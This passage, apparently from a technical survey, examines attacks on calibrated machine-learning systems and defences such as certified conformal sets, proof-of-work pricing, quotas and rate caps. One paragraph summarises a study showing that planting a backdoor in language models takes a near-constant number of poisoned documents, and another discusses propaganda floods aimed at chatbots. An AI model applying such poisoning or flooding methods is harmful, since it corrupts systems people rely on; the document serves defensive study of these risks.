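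That protection adds few answers to each set, but protection against altered pictures can add far more. When the defence allowed for small changes to three calibration pictures, the average set had 1.84 of the ten possible answers. Allowing for changes to every calibration picture raised the average to 3.17, and doubling the permitted size of each change raised it to 7.32.

### Guarantees for a single case

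Average coverage can stay near 90% while an attacker changes the one prediction set he cares about. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) therefore defines two guarantees for individual sets. A set is coverage reliable if no attack within the attacker's budget could have removed an answer from it, and size reliable if no such attack could have added one. A reliable set can still be wrong, because about one set in ten misses the right answer even on clean data.

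These guarantees come from limiting the influence of each data point. A fixed rule divides the calibration data into separate groups, so one false label can corrupt only one group. Each group produces its own set of possible answers, and an answer enters the final set only if enough of the group sets contain it.

In the main test, ResNet18 image classifiers sorted CIFAR-10 pictures, with 1,000 pictures for calibration and 9,000 for testing. With 22 groups and 90% coverage, the formula requires an answer to appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. An answer that appears in all 22 therefore survives four false labels, but an attacker needs 18 to insert an answer that appears in none. The results show the same imbalance. More than 93% of the test sets were provably coverage reliable with four altered calibration points, and more than 87% were still provably size reliable with 15. Coverage on clean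 data was 90.2%, and the average set had 0.94 answers, so some sets were empty.

Poisoned training data are much harder to handle, because they change both the threshold and the scores of new cases. Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and combined their votes. The average set grew to 3.18 answers. With four of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures poisoned, they could certify only 34% of the sets as coverage reliable. When the attacker could alter three training points and three calibration points, the share was 31%.

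These percentages include only what the method can prove, and many of the remaining sets might survive a real attack. Still, a certificate that covers a third of cases when four of 50,000 pictures are bad is a weak basis for trusting a system. The voting also makes each classifier less accurate, especially on harder tasks, because each one learns from only a small part of the data.

### Changing the confidence and leaving the answer

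An attacker can also tamper only with new cases as they arrive. The calibration set is then clean, but the new cases are no longer exchangeable with it.

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) presented what they believed was the first general attack aimed only at a network's confidence. The attack makes tiny changes to images that lower the network's confidence when it is right and raise it when it is wrong, without changing its answer. Their example is a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who reverses the order of confidence can make the lender approve many applicants who will default.

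The attack was tested on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A ResNet50 network's accuracy stayed at 76.01%, while its Brier score (on Brier's original scale, where the worst value is 2) rose from 0.336 to 0.656. The error rate among predictions above a given confidence level, averaged over all levels, rose from 7% to 46%. In these tests the attacker saw only the network's answers and worked out the changes on ten stand-in networks. The stand-ins were also ResNet50s, which probably helped the attack, because EfficientNetB0, a different design, held up better. But when the attacker had full access to EfficientNetB0, almost all of the network's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

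The attack's one serious weakness is that the attacker needs the right answers, or a good substitute such as another accurate model, to know whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. Someone attacking a lender's model may not need either, since raising confidence in every approval would already do harm.

Obadinma and colleagues compared four attacks. The first lowers the model's confidence in every answer, and the second raises it. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, and the random attack sets it to arbitrary values. The table gives ECE on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy and a vision transformer with 93.5% accuracy. The attacks did not change either network's accuracy.

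| Attack | ECE, ResNet-50 | ECE, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| Underconfidence | 54.0% | 57.2% |
| Overconfidence | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6% | 61.6% |
| Random confidence | 55.8% | 54.9% |

Overconfidence does little damage here because the networks are usually right. It even improved the calibration of the transformer, which had been underconfident. The same attack would do more harm to a less accurate model.

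Standard detectors also performed poorly. One detected ordinary attacks on the ResNet with 98% accuracy, but its accuracy was 65.5% against the underconfidence attack and 50.5%, about chance, against the overconfidence attack. The best of the three detectors still reached 80.5% and 74.8%, respectively.

Temperature scaling, the usual fix for miscalibrated confidence, gave almost no protection against the maximum miscalibration attack. With scaling, the ResNet had an ECE of 3.4% on clean pictures, but the attack raised it to 64.3%. Temperature scaling moves the confidence of all predictions in the same direction, while the attack moves confidence in right and wrong answers in opposite directions. Adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data, reduced the ECE under attack to 43.1% but lowered accuracy by nine percentage points.

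The best result on this test, 21.8%, came from compression scaling, a method that Obadinma and colleagues designed themselves. It moves low confidences up into a narrow high range, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right and that most of the damage comes from lowered confidence. If a classifier is often wrong, the same adjustment would make it overconfident, which calibration should prevent.

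### Certified calibration

None of those defences comes with a proof. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tried to supply one. They first confirmed the danger with an attack that raised a ResNet50's ECE on ImageNet from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing any answers. An operator who monitors calibration is still vulnerable, because an attacker could worsen the figures on purpose to get the system taken offline.

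The certificates use randomised smoothing, in which the classifier averages its output over many noisy copies of a picture (100,000 in these experiments). This average can change only slowly as the picture changes, so for any permitted amount of tampering, researchers can calculate lower and upper bounds on each prediction's confidence and guarantee that the answer will stay the same.

The worst possible Brier score follows directly. Every right answer takes its lowest confidence and every wrong answer its highest. Suppose that eight of ten predictions are right, with confidences that can fall to 0.7, and two are wrong, with confidences that can rise to 0.6. No attack within the budget can push the Brier score above

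(8 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.144.

ECE is harder to bound, because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another band and change the averages of both. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst arrangement. The search may miss it, so the true maximum could be higher, and they call the result approximate. Their estimate is useful as a stress test, but only the Brier bound is strictly a certificate.

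They also trained networks on pictures altered to damage calibration. On CIFAR-10, the best of these networks had an approximate worst-case ECE of 9.97% at the smallest amount of tampering considered. At twenty times that amount, the figure was 47.08%, compared with 56.36% after ordinary adversarial training. Even the larger amount is barely visible, since it is enough to switch one colour of one pixel from zero to full strength. With a bound of 47%, a triage team has almost no basis for deciding whether a report marked 30% deserves an hour of work.

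### A share of the data or a fixed number

All of these proofs assume that the attacker stays within the budget, but nothing forces the attacker to do so. This problem is worst for flooding, because a flooder adds cases to the data and so decides what share is bad.

He may not even need false labels. An obviously worthless report that the classifier confidently and correctly calls spam has a very low score. If m such reports enter a calibration set alongside n genuine ones, the coverage of genuine reports falls to about

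0.9 − 0.1 × m/n.

With 1,000 genuine reports and 1,000 spam reports, coverage of the genuine ones is 80%. With 9,000 spam reports, it is close to zero. If that mixture keeps arriving, the system still achieves 90% coverage overall, because it handles nearly all the spam correctly and spam is nine-tenths of the stream. An attacker who can produce badly fitting cases needs only 111 of them to put every answer in every set. They move the threshold from the 901st score to the 1,001st in the longer list, which is one of his own, so he can make it as high as necessary.

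Earlier research on poisoning the initial training of language models assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the text, which made very large datasets look safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (fragments of text). Planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, took nearly the same number of malicious documents at every size. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a model to a task.

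The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the same number of documents made up a share about 43 times smaller. With a budget of "at most 0.1% of the data", an attacker could therefore corrupt about 43 times as many documents in the largest dataset as in the smallest. The budget has to be a number of documents, and the proof has to hold for that number. Scholten and Günnemann's method counts individual points, but it could handle only a few poisoned training points, and dividing a language model's training text into 100 parts would produce 100 much weaker models.

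More data can dilute the effect of poisoned cases on counts and thresholds, but apparently do not do the same for a network's learned behaviour. In the calibration example, 20 altered cases reduce coverage by two percentage points among 1,000 cases but by only 0.2 points among 10,000, because each altered case shifts the threshold by one place, however carefully the attacker chose it. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, which may be why adding more ordinary text does so little to weaken the backdoor.

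Defenders can reasonably respond by leaving the huge training set exposed and protecting the small calibration set, since a thousand cases are few enough to check by hand. Scholten and Günnemann note that poisoned training data cannot break the average coverage guarantee as long as the calibration cases remain exchangeable with new ones. A sabotaged classifier gets worse scores on the clean calibration set, so the threshold rises and the prediction sets grow to compensate. A protected calibration set containing only genuine reports also defeats the flood described above. Genuine new reports keep their 90% coverage however much spam arrives with them, provided that these reports still resemble those in the calibration set.

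The reply works less well against a backdoor, because inputs that contain the trigger look nothing like the calibration cases and the guarantee does not extend to them. Scholten and Günnemann add that an attacker who knows the calibration set in advance could make the classifier behave well on those cases and badly on others. The set therefore needs to be kept secret as well as protected from tampering.

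Defenders can also use a certificate without knowing the attacker's budget. With 1,000 calibration cases and the ordinary threshold, coverage stays at 85% or more unless someone has altered over 50 of the cases. A triage team can compare that figure of 50 with what it knows about its records: how many people can edit them, how many labels each person enters in a week, and how many of those labels a second person checks. The comparison is harder if the labels come from the public, because one person can get around a limit of 20 labels per account by opening a hundred accounts.

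## The case for controlling who can submit and how much

A limit on corrupted data protects a system only if something stops an attacker from exceeding it. Admission control enforces the limit when signals are submitted, by charging for them, setting quotas or checking identities. It does not require anyone to work out which signals are false, and it works the same way with any model.

### What an attack costs

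Suppose that an attack brings a gain of G and takes m signals, each costing the attacker c. It pays only if

G > m × c.

A defender can use the certified methods to find out how large m is, but even a large m is no obstacle if signals cost almost nothing. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 111 badly fitting cases to put every answer in every prediction set. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) gives the market rate for spam email as 0.005 cents per message. At that rate, the 111 cases would cost about half a cent.

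If each submission cost $1, the same attack would cost $111, while an honest person with one report would pay $1. Pricing therefore works best when attackers need many signals and honest users need few. It does little against an attacker who needs only one well-timed signal. A longer settlement window may help more in that case.

### Charging for each message

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring computing time, rather than money, to send an email. They wanted to "restrain, but not prohibit" access. The sender's computer would first solve a puzzle that takes, say, 10 seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. One of their puzzles is to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. For a prime of the length they suggest, finding the number takes about a thousand multiplications, while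 checking it takes one.

The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender can't reuse an old answer. Solving a thousand puzzles takes about a thousand times as long as solving one. At 10 seconds each, a computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day. Dwork and Naor allowed recipients to accept mail from regular correspondents without a puzzle, and allowed an authority to use a secret shortcut to send approved bulk mail for a fee.

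Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spamming unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's machine cost up to $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want another $1 for labour. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message and might do so again. At that price, a spammer would break even by sending 2,000 messages a day, so each puzzle had to take at least 43.2 seconds. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so the limit was 33 times normal use. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the puzzles whose speed varied least between machines ran four times faster on the best than on the worst, which reduced the margin to about eight times normal use.

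Spammers could also steal computing time. If they shared a million hijacked computers, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each computer to 250 messages a day. To enforce that limit, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. The limit would be only about four times normal use.

Many honest senders exceed the average by more than that. Laurie and Clayton examined one weekday's email from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. A limit of eight times the average would have affected 0.62% of them, and a limit of four times the average, 1.56%. Hourly limits would have affected 5% to 13%, because many people switch on their computers only when they need them, while spammers can solve puzzles all day.

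The prices and machine speeds date from 2004, but the difficulty remains wherever honest users send many messages and attackers can get cheap computing power. A service whose users submit one report a year could charge much more per report than an email provider could per message, but it may not want to. For example, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, refused to charge for reports of security flaws.

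A system can require more computation from senders it has less reason to trust. *When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) proposes a 10-second puzzle for senders whose last 14 messages passed a spam filter, and a 350-second puzzle for new senders and those whose recent messages include suspected spam. In a simulation, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders spent 52.

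Most of the work honest senders had to do came from false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sender's last 14 messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or 13%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance rises to 51%, so about half of all honest messages would need the longer puzzle. Missed spam matters much less, since a filter that catches only 30% of spam will still catch at least one of a spammer's last 14 messages more than 99% of the time.

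Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* similarly proposed using existing filters to impose the proof-of-work burden selectively on spam. Both schemes spare most honest senders, but they again need a classifier to tell good messages from bad, and avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of admission control.

### One attacker, many identities

A quota needs no classifier and costs honest users nothing if they stay below it. But it applies to identities, and one person may have many. If each identity can send L signals and costs a to obtain, an attack pays only if

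G > m × (c + a/L).

When new identities are free, a is zero and the quota adds nothing to the cost.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that, without a central authority, it is hard to stop one attacker from posing as many participants. Two strangers on a network can prove they are separate only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two puzzles in the time a computer needs for one. An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as at least 100 participants.

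All participants also have to take the test at the same time. If newcomers can take a five-minute test whenever they arrive, one ordinary computer can pass it 288 times a day under different names. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem either. If each newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker with q identities can admit as many more as he likes.

Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority to tie each identity to a separate party. The authority could be an organisation that issues certificates, or an indirect one such as the body that allocates internet addresses.

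### GateDrain: overloading a calibrated system

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, studied a system that uses calibrated probabilities to ration a scarce resource. A small image classifier on the user's device takes 1.3 milliseconds per picture. If its top answer is at least 0.72 more probable than the runner-up, the device keeps that answer. Otherwise, it sends the picture to a larger model on a shared cloud server, which takes 27.4 milliseconds.

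The arrangement works well without an attack. Temperature scaling reduced the small model's ECE from 14.8% to 2.3%. Alone, the small model was right on 74.3% of CIFAR-100 pictures and the large model on 90.8%. Together they were right on 89.8% while escalating only 46% to the large model.

The attack makes small changes to pictures so that the small model becomes less certain. In a test on 1,000 pictures, an attacker with full access to the small model changed each pixel by at most 3% of its range. This raised the escalation rate from 46.3% to 99.9% without increasing the number of requests. On the 999 pictures that escalated, the changes also lowered the accuracy of a separately trained version of the large model from 90.6% to 82.4%. An attacker who could see only whether a picture went to the cloud reached an escalation rate of 88.5%, after up to 31 trial queries per picture.

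Gu and colleagues tested 12 ways of cleaning up pictures before classification, including compression, added noise and blurring filters. Some helped a little against an attacker who didn't know about them. When the attacker accounted for the cleaning method, the escalation rate returned to at least 99.8% in every case. Some of the filters also made the small model less accurate on unaltered pictures.

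Even a model that resisted every altered picture would leave the server exposed, because an attacker could send ordinary pictures that the small model is uncertain about. In 99.2% of simulated trials, an attacker who drew eight ordinary pictures at random found at least one that escalated. The small model's uncertainty about such pictures may be justified, so better calibration would not stop the attack. This is the strongest argument in the study for defending the entry channel instead of the model.

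### When the server runs out of capacity

Let λ_b and λ_a be the number of requests per second from honest users and attackers, and let q_b and q_a be the shares of those requests that escalate. The load on the cloud server is

λ_c = λ_b q_b + λ_a q_a.

Now let Λ be the total number of requests per second and φ the attackers' share of them. If the server can handle μ requests per second, it reaches its limit when

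φ* = (μ/Λ − q_b)/(q_a − q_b).

The simulated system receives 50 pictures per second, and its server can handle 36.5, or 73% of them. About 46% of honest users' pictures and essentially all of the attackers' are escalated to the server, so without an attack it receives 23 per second. The server reaches capacity when attackers send a fraction φ* = (0.73 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46) = 0.50 of all pictures. It then receives 11.5 per second from honest users and 25 from attackers.

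The average computing time per attacker request only about doubles, but delays grow much faster as the queue fills. Gu and colleagues measured the delay that only the slowest 1% of honest cloud requests exceed. When attackers sent half of the pictures, this delay rose 10.46-fold, from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds.

That figure comes from one configuration, with randomly timed requests, a queue of 64 and a single server that handles one picture at a time. Other arrival patterns gave increases of 2.26 to 12.8 times. At 30 requests per second instead of 50, the tail delay rose by a factor of only 1.6. The simulation also leaves out network delays and the option of adding servers as demand rises. The load equation applies more widely, and anyone running a similar system can use it with their own numbers.

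### Bounded Escalation

The defence that Gu and colleagues propose, Bounded Escalation, accepts that attackers will fool the small model and limits how many escalated pictures reach the server. It has four parts:

- Each source can escalate an average of 0.69 pictures per second, with bursts of up to five. The average is one and a half times what an honest user needs.
- Half of the 64 places in the system are off limits to unauthenticated users, meaning those who have not proved which account they hold.
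- Authenticated users go first when the server becomes free.
- An optional global cap limits all unauthenticated users together to an average of 14.95 escalations per second, with bursts of up to 20.

When the server rejects a picture, the user still gets the small model's answer.

The limits per source fail against Sybil identities for a simple reason. Over W seconds, a source with a burst allowance of B and an average rate of R can get at most B + RW requests through. For n sources the maximum is

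n(B + RW),

which an attacker can raise by opening more accounts. In the simulation, 25 attackers together tried to escalate 25 pictures per second. With one identity each, their quotas held them to about 17 per second. With ten identities each, every identity sent only 0.1 per second and all 25 got past the quotas. The 250 identities could have sent up to 172 per second on average, almost five times the server's capacity.

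With a burst allowance b and an average rate r, the global cap limits the total to b + rW, however many identities there are. But it cannot tell honest unauthenticated users from attackers. If honest users send h requests per second, attackers send x, and together they exceed the cap, the share rejected is about

1 − r/(h + x).

The 13 honest unauthenticated users in the simulation escalated about 6 pictures per second. Adding the attackers' 25 gives 31 requests for 14.95 places, so the formula predicts a rejection rate of 52%, close to the simulated rate of 52.1%. If the attackers doubled their rate, the predicted rejection rate would rise to 73%.

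The table shows tail delays in milliseconds for honest requests that reached the server. The last two columns are for the attack with 250 identities.

| Defence | Authenticated users, 25 attacker identities | Authenticated users, 250 attacker identities | All honest users | Honest unauthenticated requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,736 | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Limits per source | 252 | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8% |
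| Reserved capacity | 886 | 886 | 878 | 1.9% |
| Priority | 77 | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8% |
| All three | 75 | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| All three and global cap | 72 | 72 | 85 | 52.1% |

Priority protects authenticated users by making everyone else wait longer. Reserved capacity alone roughly halves the tail delay for honest users as a whole, but only the defence with the global cap brings it below 100 milliseconds. A separate test suggests that the cap accounts for most of this reduction. Used alone, the cap brought honest users' tail delay down to 94 milliseconds and rejected 51.9% of honest unauthenticated requests, close to the results of the full defence. The other measures become important when the cap is looser. With a cap of 32 per second, the tail delay for authenticated users was 76 milliseconds with the full defence and 1,623 milliseconds with the cap alone.

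The cap also lowers accuracy, because more users have to accept the small model's answer. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy across all honest users would fall from 89.7% to 85.5%. They calculated this from the models' accuracy on clean pictures and did not measure it in a running system. Nearly all of the loss would fall on unauthenticated users. They make up just over half of honest users, so their accuracy would fall by about eight percentage points.

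### Insiders and newcomers

The main objection to admission control is that it favours insiders and silences honest newcomers. Under the full defence, authenticated users lost 1.3% of their escalations, while honest unauthenticated users lost 52.1%. Gu and colleagues consider this setting unsuitable for services with many anonymous users.

In the triage example, Group B sends 50 of the 150 true reports each week. A cap that rejected half of B's reports at random would reject about 25 true ones. B's observed rate would stay near 6.25%, so a team that monitored only the rates would not notice the loss.

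In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis, websites that their users write and edit together, that suddenly began requiring an account to contribute. Low-quality edits fell sharply, but most of the contributions the requirement deterred were of higher quality. People who already had accounts also contributed less, possibly because they no longer had newcomers' edits to respond to.

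The trade-off may differ for a triage system. Most edits on those wikis were presumably good to begin with, whereas about 94% of Group B's reports are false. Even a barrier that deterred true and false reports at the same rate would mostly keep out false ones. Whether such a barrier is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed true report does.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) argue that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when people can change names freely. In their model, strangers meet at random and each can gain by cheating the other. If a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than treating newcomers poorly until they build a good record. An entry fee would make newcomers easier to trust, but it would exclude people who have little to gain from taking part.

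Defenders of admission control can reply that an open system under attack doesn't serve newcomers well either. In the GateDrain simulation, about 95% of the honest requests that reached the server took more than 100 milliseconds during an attack with no defence, compared with 8% when there was no attack. If the cap rejects a newcomer's request, the newcomer at least gets the small model's answer immediately.

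Friedman and Resnick also propose a way to avoid most of the unfairness. An authority would give each person one free, anonymous identifier for each community and would never replace it. Newcomers would then not need to pay a fee or go through a period of distrust, because nobody could escape a bad record by getting a new identifier. In the GateDrain simulation, allowing each attacker only one identity would reduce the 250-identity attack to the 25-identity one. Per-source limits would then reduce the tail delay for authenticated users from 1,736 to 252 milliseconds without a global cap.

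People would have to trust the authority to issue identifiers fairly, and attackers could still buy or steal them. Gu and colleagues did not test attacks through stolen accounts, and proof of origin cannot show that the rightful owner still controls an identifier. But identifiers that can be stolen are still useful if stealing them is expensive. If a stolen identifier cost $20 and allowed five reports, the attacker who needed 111 false cases would have to buy 23 identifiers for $460, while honest users would pay nothing.

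## Flooding: whether volume alone ruins a calibrated rate

Fees and quotas make a flood harder to send, but a service open to strangers may still receive one. In the triage example, suppose someone sends 2,000 worthless reports in one week through Group B, the senders without a good record, and nobody imitates Source A or falsifies a label.

| Sender | Reports, normal week | Reports, flood week | True reports | Rate, normal week | Rate, flood week |
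|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 200 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Group B | 800 | 2,800 | 50 | 6.25% | 1.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 | 15% | 5% |

### Before and after recalibration

At the earlier threshold of 20%, the team already ignored Group B, so the flood would make no difference. Suppose instead that catching a true report saves 20 hours of work, which lowers the threshold to 5%. Staff then spend 800 hours on B's reports in a normal week and save 1,000.

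Until the system recalibrates, it still gives each of B's reports a probability of 6.25%. That implies 175 true reports among the 2,800, but only 50 are true. ECE for the whole stream rises from zero to 4.2 percentage points. Every report from B stays above the threshold, so the team would have to work 2,800 hours to save the same 1,000 hours.

Recalibration lowers B's stated probability to 1.8% and brings ECE back to zero. But the system is now much less useful, because the team ignores everything from B, including the 50 true reports. If the team knows only who sent a report, ignoring B is the right decision while the flood lasts, because investigating would take 1,800 more hours than it saved.

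A different error appears once the flood stops. With a four-week recalibration window, B's rate is

(4 × 50)/(4 × 800 + 2,000) = 3.8%

for as long as the flood week stays in the window. The true rate is 6.25% again, but the team ignores B for four more weeks and misses another 200 true reports. A one-week window would fall further, to 1.8%, and recover after one week. A window longer than ten weeks would never fall below 5%. The worst choice is nine weeks, where the rate falls only to 4.9% but stays there for nine weeks, at a cost of 450 true reports. Long windows have their own disadvantage, since they are slow to register a real change in a source.

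An attacker could do this with far fewer than 2,000 reports. Pushing a group's weekly rate k/n below a threshold t takes more than

k/t − n

worthless reports. For B, that is 50/0.05 − 800 = 200 a week. For A it is 1,800, even though A sends only a quarter as many reports as B. Groups just above the threshold are the easiest to push below it, and these are often the newcomers that admission control already treats worst.

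### Axelsson's calculation for intrusion alarms

Small changes in volume matter most when true cases are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked this out for programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The chance that a given record belongs to an intrusion is then 20 in a million, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

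Let I stand for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(I|A) = P(I)P(A|I) / [P(I)P(A|I) + P(not I)P(A|not I)].

P(A|I) is the detection rate, and P(A|not I) is the false-alarm rate. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000. Then

P(I|A) = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67,

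so a third of the alarms are still false. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces the result to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. The false-alarm rate matters so much because harmless records outnumber the others by 50,000 to one.

Axelsson expected a security officer to stop responding long before that. Research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. He acknowledged that nobody had tested this with intrusion detectors. He also cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

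If a flood in his example increases harmless traffic tenfold, while the number of intrusions and the detector's error rates stay the same, P(I) falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The share of alarms that are real then falls from 67% to 17%.

That assumes ordinary traffic, but an attacker can deliberately send traffic that sets off the alarm. Krebs (2001) reported in *Intrusion Detection Systems* that the FBI's cyber-crime division warned in March 2001 of a software package that could disable an intrusion detector by flooding it. Two such programs, Stick and Snot, built their traffic from the list of attack patterns used by Snort, a freely available detector. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) call them "IDS stimulators" (IDS stands for intrusion detection system) when discussing how to test detectors.

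A flood of alerts could fill the detector's storage, arrive faster than the detector could record it, or bury a real intrusion among false ones. In Axelsson's example, adding 1,000 forged alerts to a day with two real alerts and one false one would reduce the share of alerts that are real from 67% to 0.2%. A lower false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would not help, because the forged alerts match the patterns the detector is supposed to report.

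### Correcting for a changed base rate

A system can try to adjust to a flood before anyone has labelled the new reports. Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published the standard correction in 2002. If p is the stated probability of a report, π the old base rate and π′ the new one, the corrected probability is

p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

This is Bayes' rule with a new base rate. Suppose a classifier read each of B's reports and gave one a probability of 30% when B's base rate was 6.25%. At a base rate of 1.8%, the same report should get about 10%.

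The correction assumes label shift, meaning that the proportions of true and false reports change but each kind looks the same as before. Under that assumption, a system can estimate π′ without labels. Saerens and his co-authors start from the old base rate, correct all the probabilities, take their average as the new base rate and repeat until it settles. Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola proposed another method in 2018, which uses the classifier's known error rates. Let d be the share of true reports that the classifier flags, f the share of false ones and s the share of all new reports. With two classes, their estimate is

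π′ = (s − f)/(d − f).

Suppose the classifier flags 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones. If the 2,000 junk reports resemble earlier false reports, it flags 40 true and 275 false reports, or 11.25% of the 2,800. The formula then gives (0.1125 − 0.10)/0.70 = 1.8%, which is the correct share of true reports. The estimate is wrong if the junk looks different from earlier false reports.

| Junk reports in the flood | Share of junk flagged | Share of all B reports flagged | Estimated base rate | True base rate |
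|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like earlier false reports | 10% | 11.25% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| More convincing | 40% | 32.7% | 32.4% | 1.8% |
| Obviously worthless | 0% | 4.1% | −8.4% | 1.8% |

In the second case, the system estimates that true reports have become five times as common, so it raises the 30% report to about 75% even though the added reports are junk. In the third case, the estimate is negative, which in practice is treated as a base rate of zero and makes every corrected probability zero. But the classifier has flagged the same 115 reports as in a normal week, and 40 of them are still true, so the system would have done better without the correction.

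An operator who sees a negative estimate can tell that the assumption is false, but 32.4% looks possible. Staff could quickly expose the error by manually checking 100 of B's reports, drawn at random. They should find about 32 true ones if the estimate is right and about two if it is not.

Label-shift correction suits changes that nobody designed, such as a disease becoming more common in winter. It suits flooding less well, because the attacker writes the junk and has no reason to make it resemble earlier junk.

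### Junk that teaches a spam filter the wrong lesson

Junk can also damage the classifier itself, even if every label is correct. Blaine Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 with SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from a user's own email. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail:

score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word).

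In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing a very large number of ordinary words. The user correctly marks the emails as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

If a user has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that appears in two spam messages and 20 legitimate ones scores 0.04/(0.04 + 0.4) = 0.09, so the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. After 100 attack emails containing the word, it appears in 102 of 5,100 spam messages, or 2%, and its score is 2/(2 + 0.4) = 0.83. A word ten times as common in both kinds of mail would rise only from 0.09 to 0.37. The attack therefore raises the scores of rarer words most, such as names and technical terms, which may be the best evidence that a message is genuine.

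Nelson and colleagues found that dictionary-attack emails making up 1% of the training messages caused a spam filter to misclassify about 36% of legitimate mail. The volume was small, but each email changed the counts for thousands of words. Their best defence trained the filter with and without each new message and rejected any message that made it noticeably worse on mail with known labels. In a small test, this caught all the dictionary-attack emails without rejecting ordinary spam.

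### Whether mass-published propaganda changes chatbot answers

Researchers disagree about whether volume alone has a similar effect on chatbots, which learn from web pages and often search the web before answering. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, put out an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network had influenced the chatbots by flooding search results and training data.

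Maxim Alyukov and colleagues challenged this in the *HKS Misinformation Review* later that year. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly with a warning that the source was disputed. They attributed these references to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little. When a chatbot searches the web for such a topic, it may find only the propaganda.

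The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard tested only claims that the network was known to push, and some of its prompts were leading or written from the viewpoint of someone who wanted to spread the claim. Neither study compared the same chatbot with and without the network's articles, which would be needed to settle the dispute. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested four chatbots and found that about 18% of their answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. Loaded questions drew more such citations than neutral ones. But an answer can cite such a source without repeating a falsehood, so this figure doesn't settle the dispute either.

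The two explanations also overlap, because a flood's effect would depend on how much else there is on the same question. Thirty copies of a false story make up 1% of the relevant material if 3,000 reliable pages cover the question, but 91% if only three do. Millions of articles might therefore matter only for a few obscure questions. The evidence so far supports a worry about gaps in coverage more than a claim that volume alone changes chatbots' answers in general.

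### Security reports to curl

The best-documented recent flood of reports, sent to the software project curl, involved no known attacker. Since April 2019, curl had offered a bounty of roughly $500 to $5,000 for each confirmed security flaw. *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), by curl's founder and lead developer Daniel Stenberg, lists 477 reports received by October 2024, of which 73 (about 15%) were real vulnerabilities and 92 were ordinary bugs. Most of the rest took only a few minutes to dismiss, but Stenberg was already more worried about long, well-written reports that turned out to be wrong.

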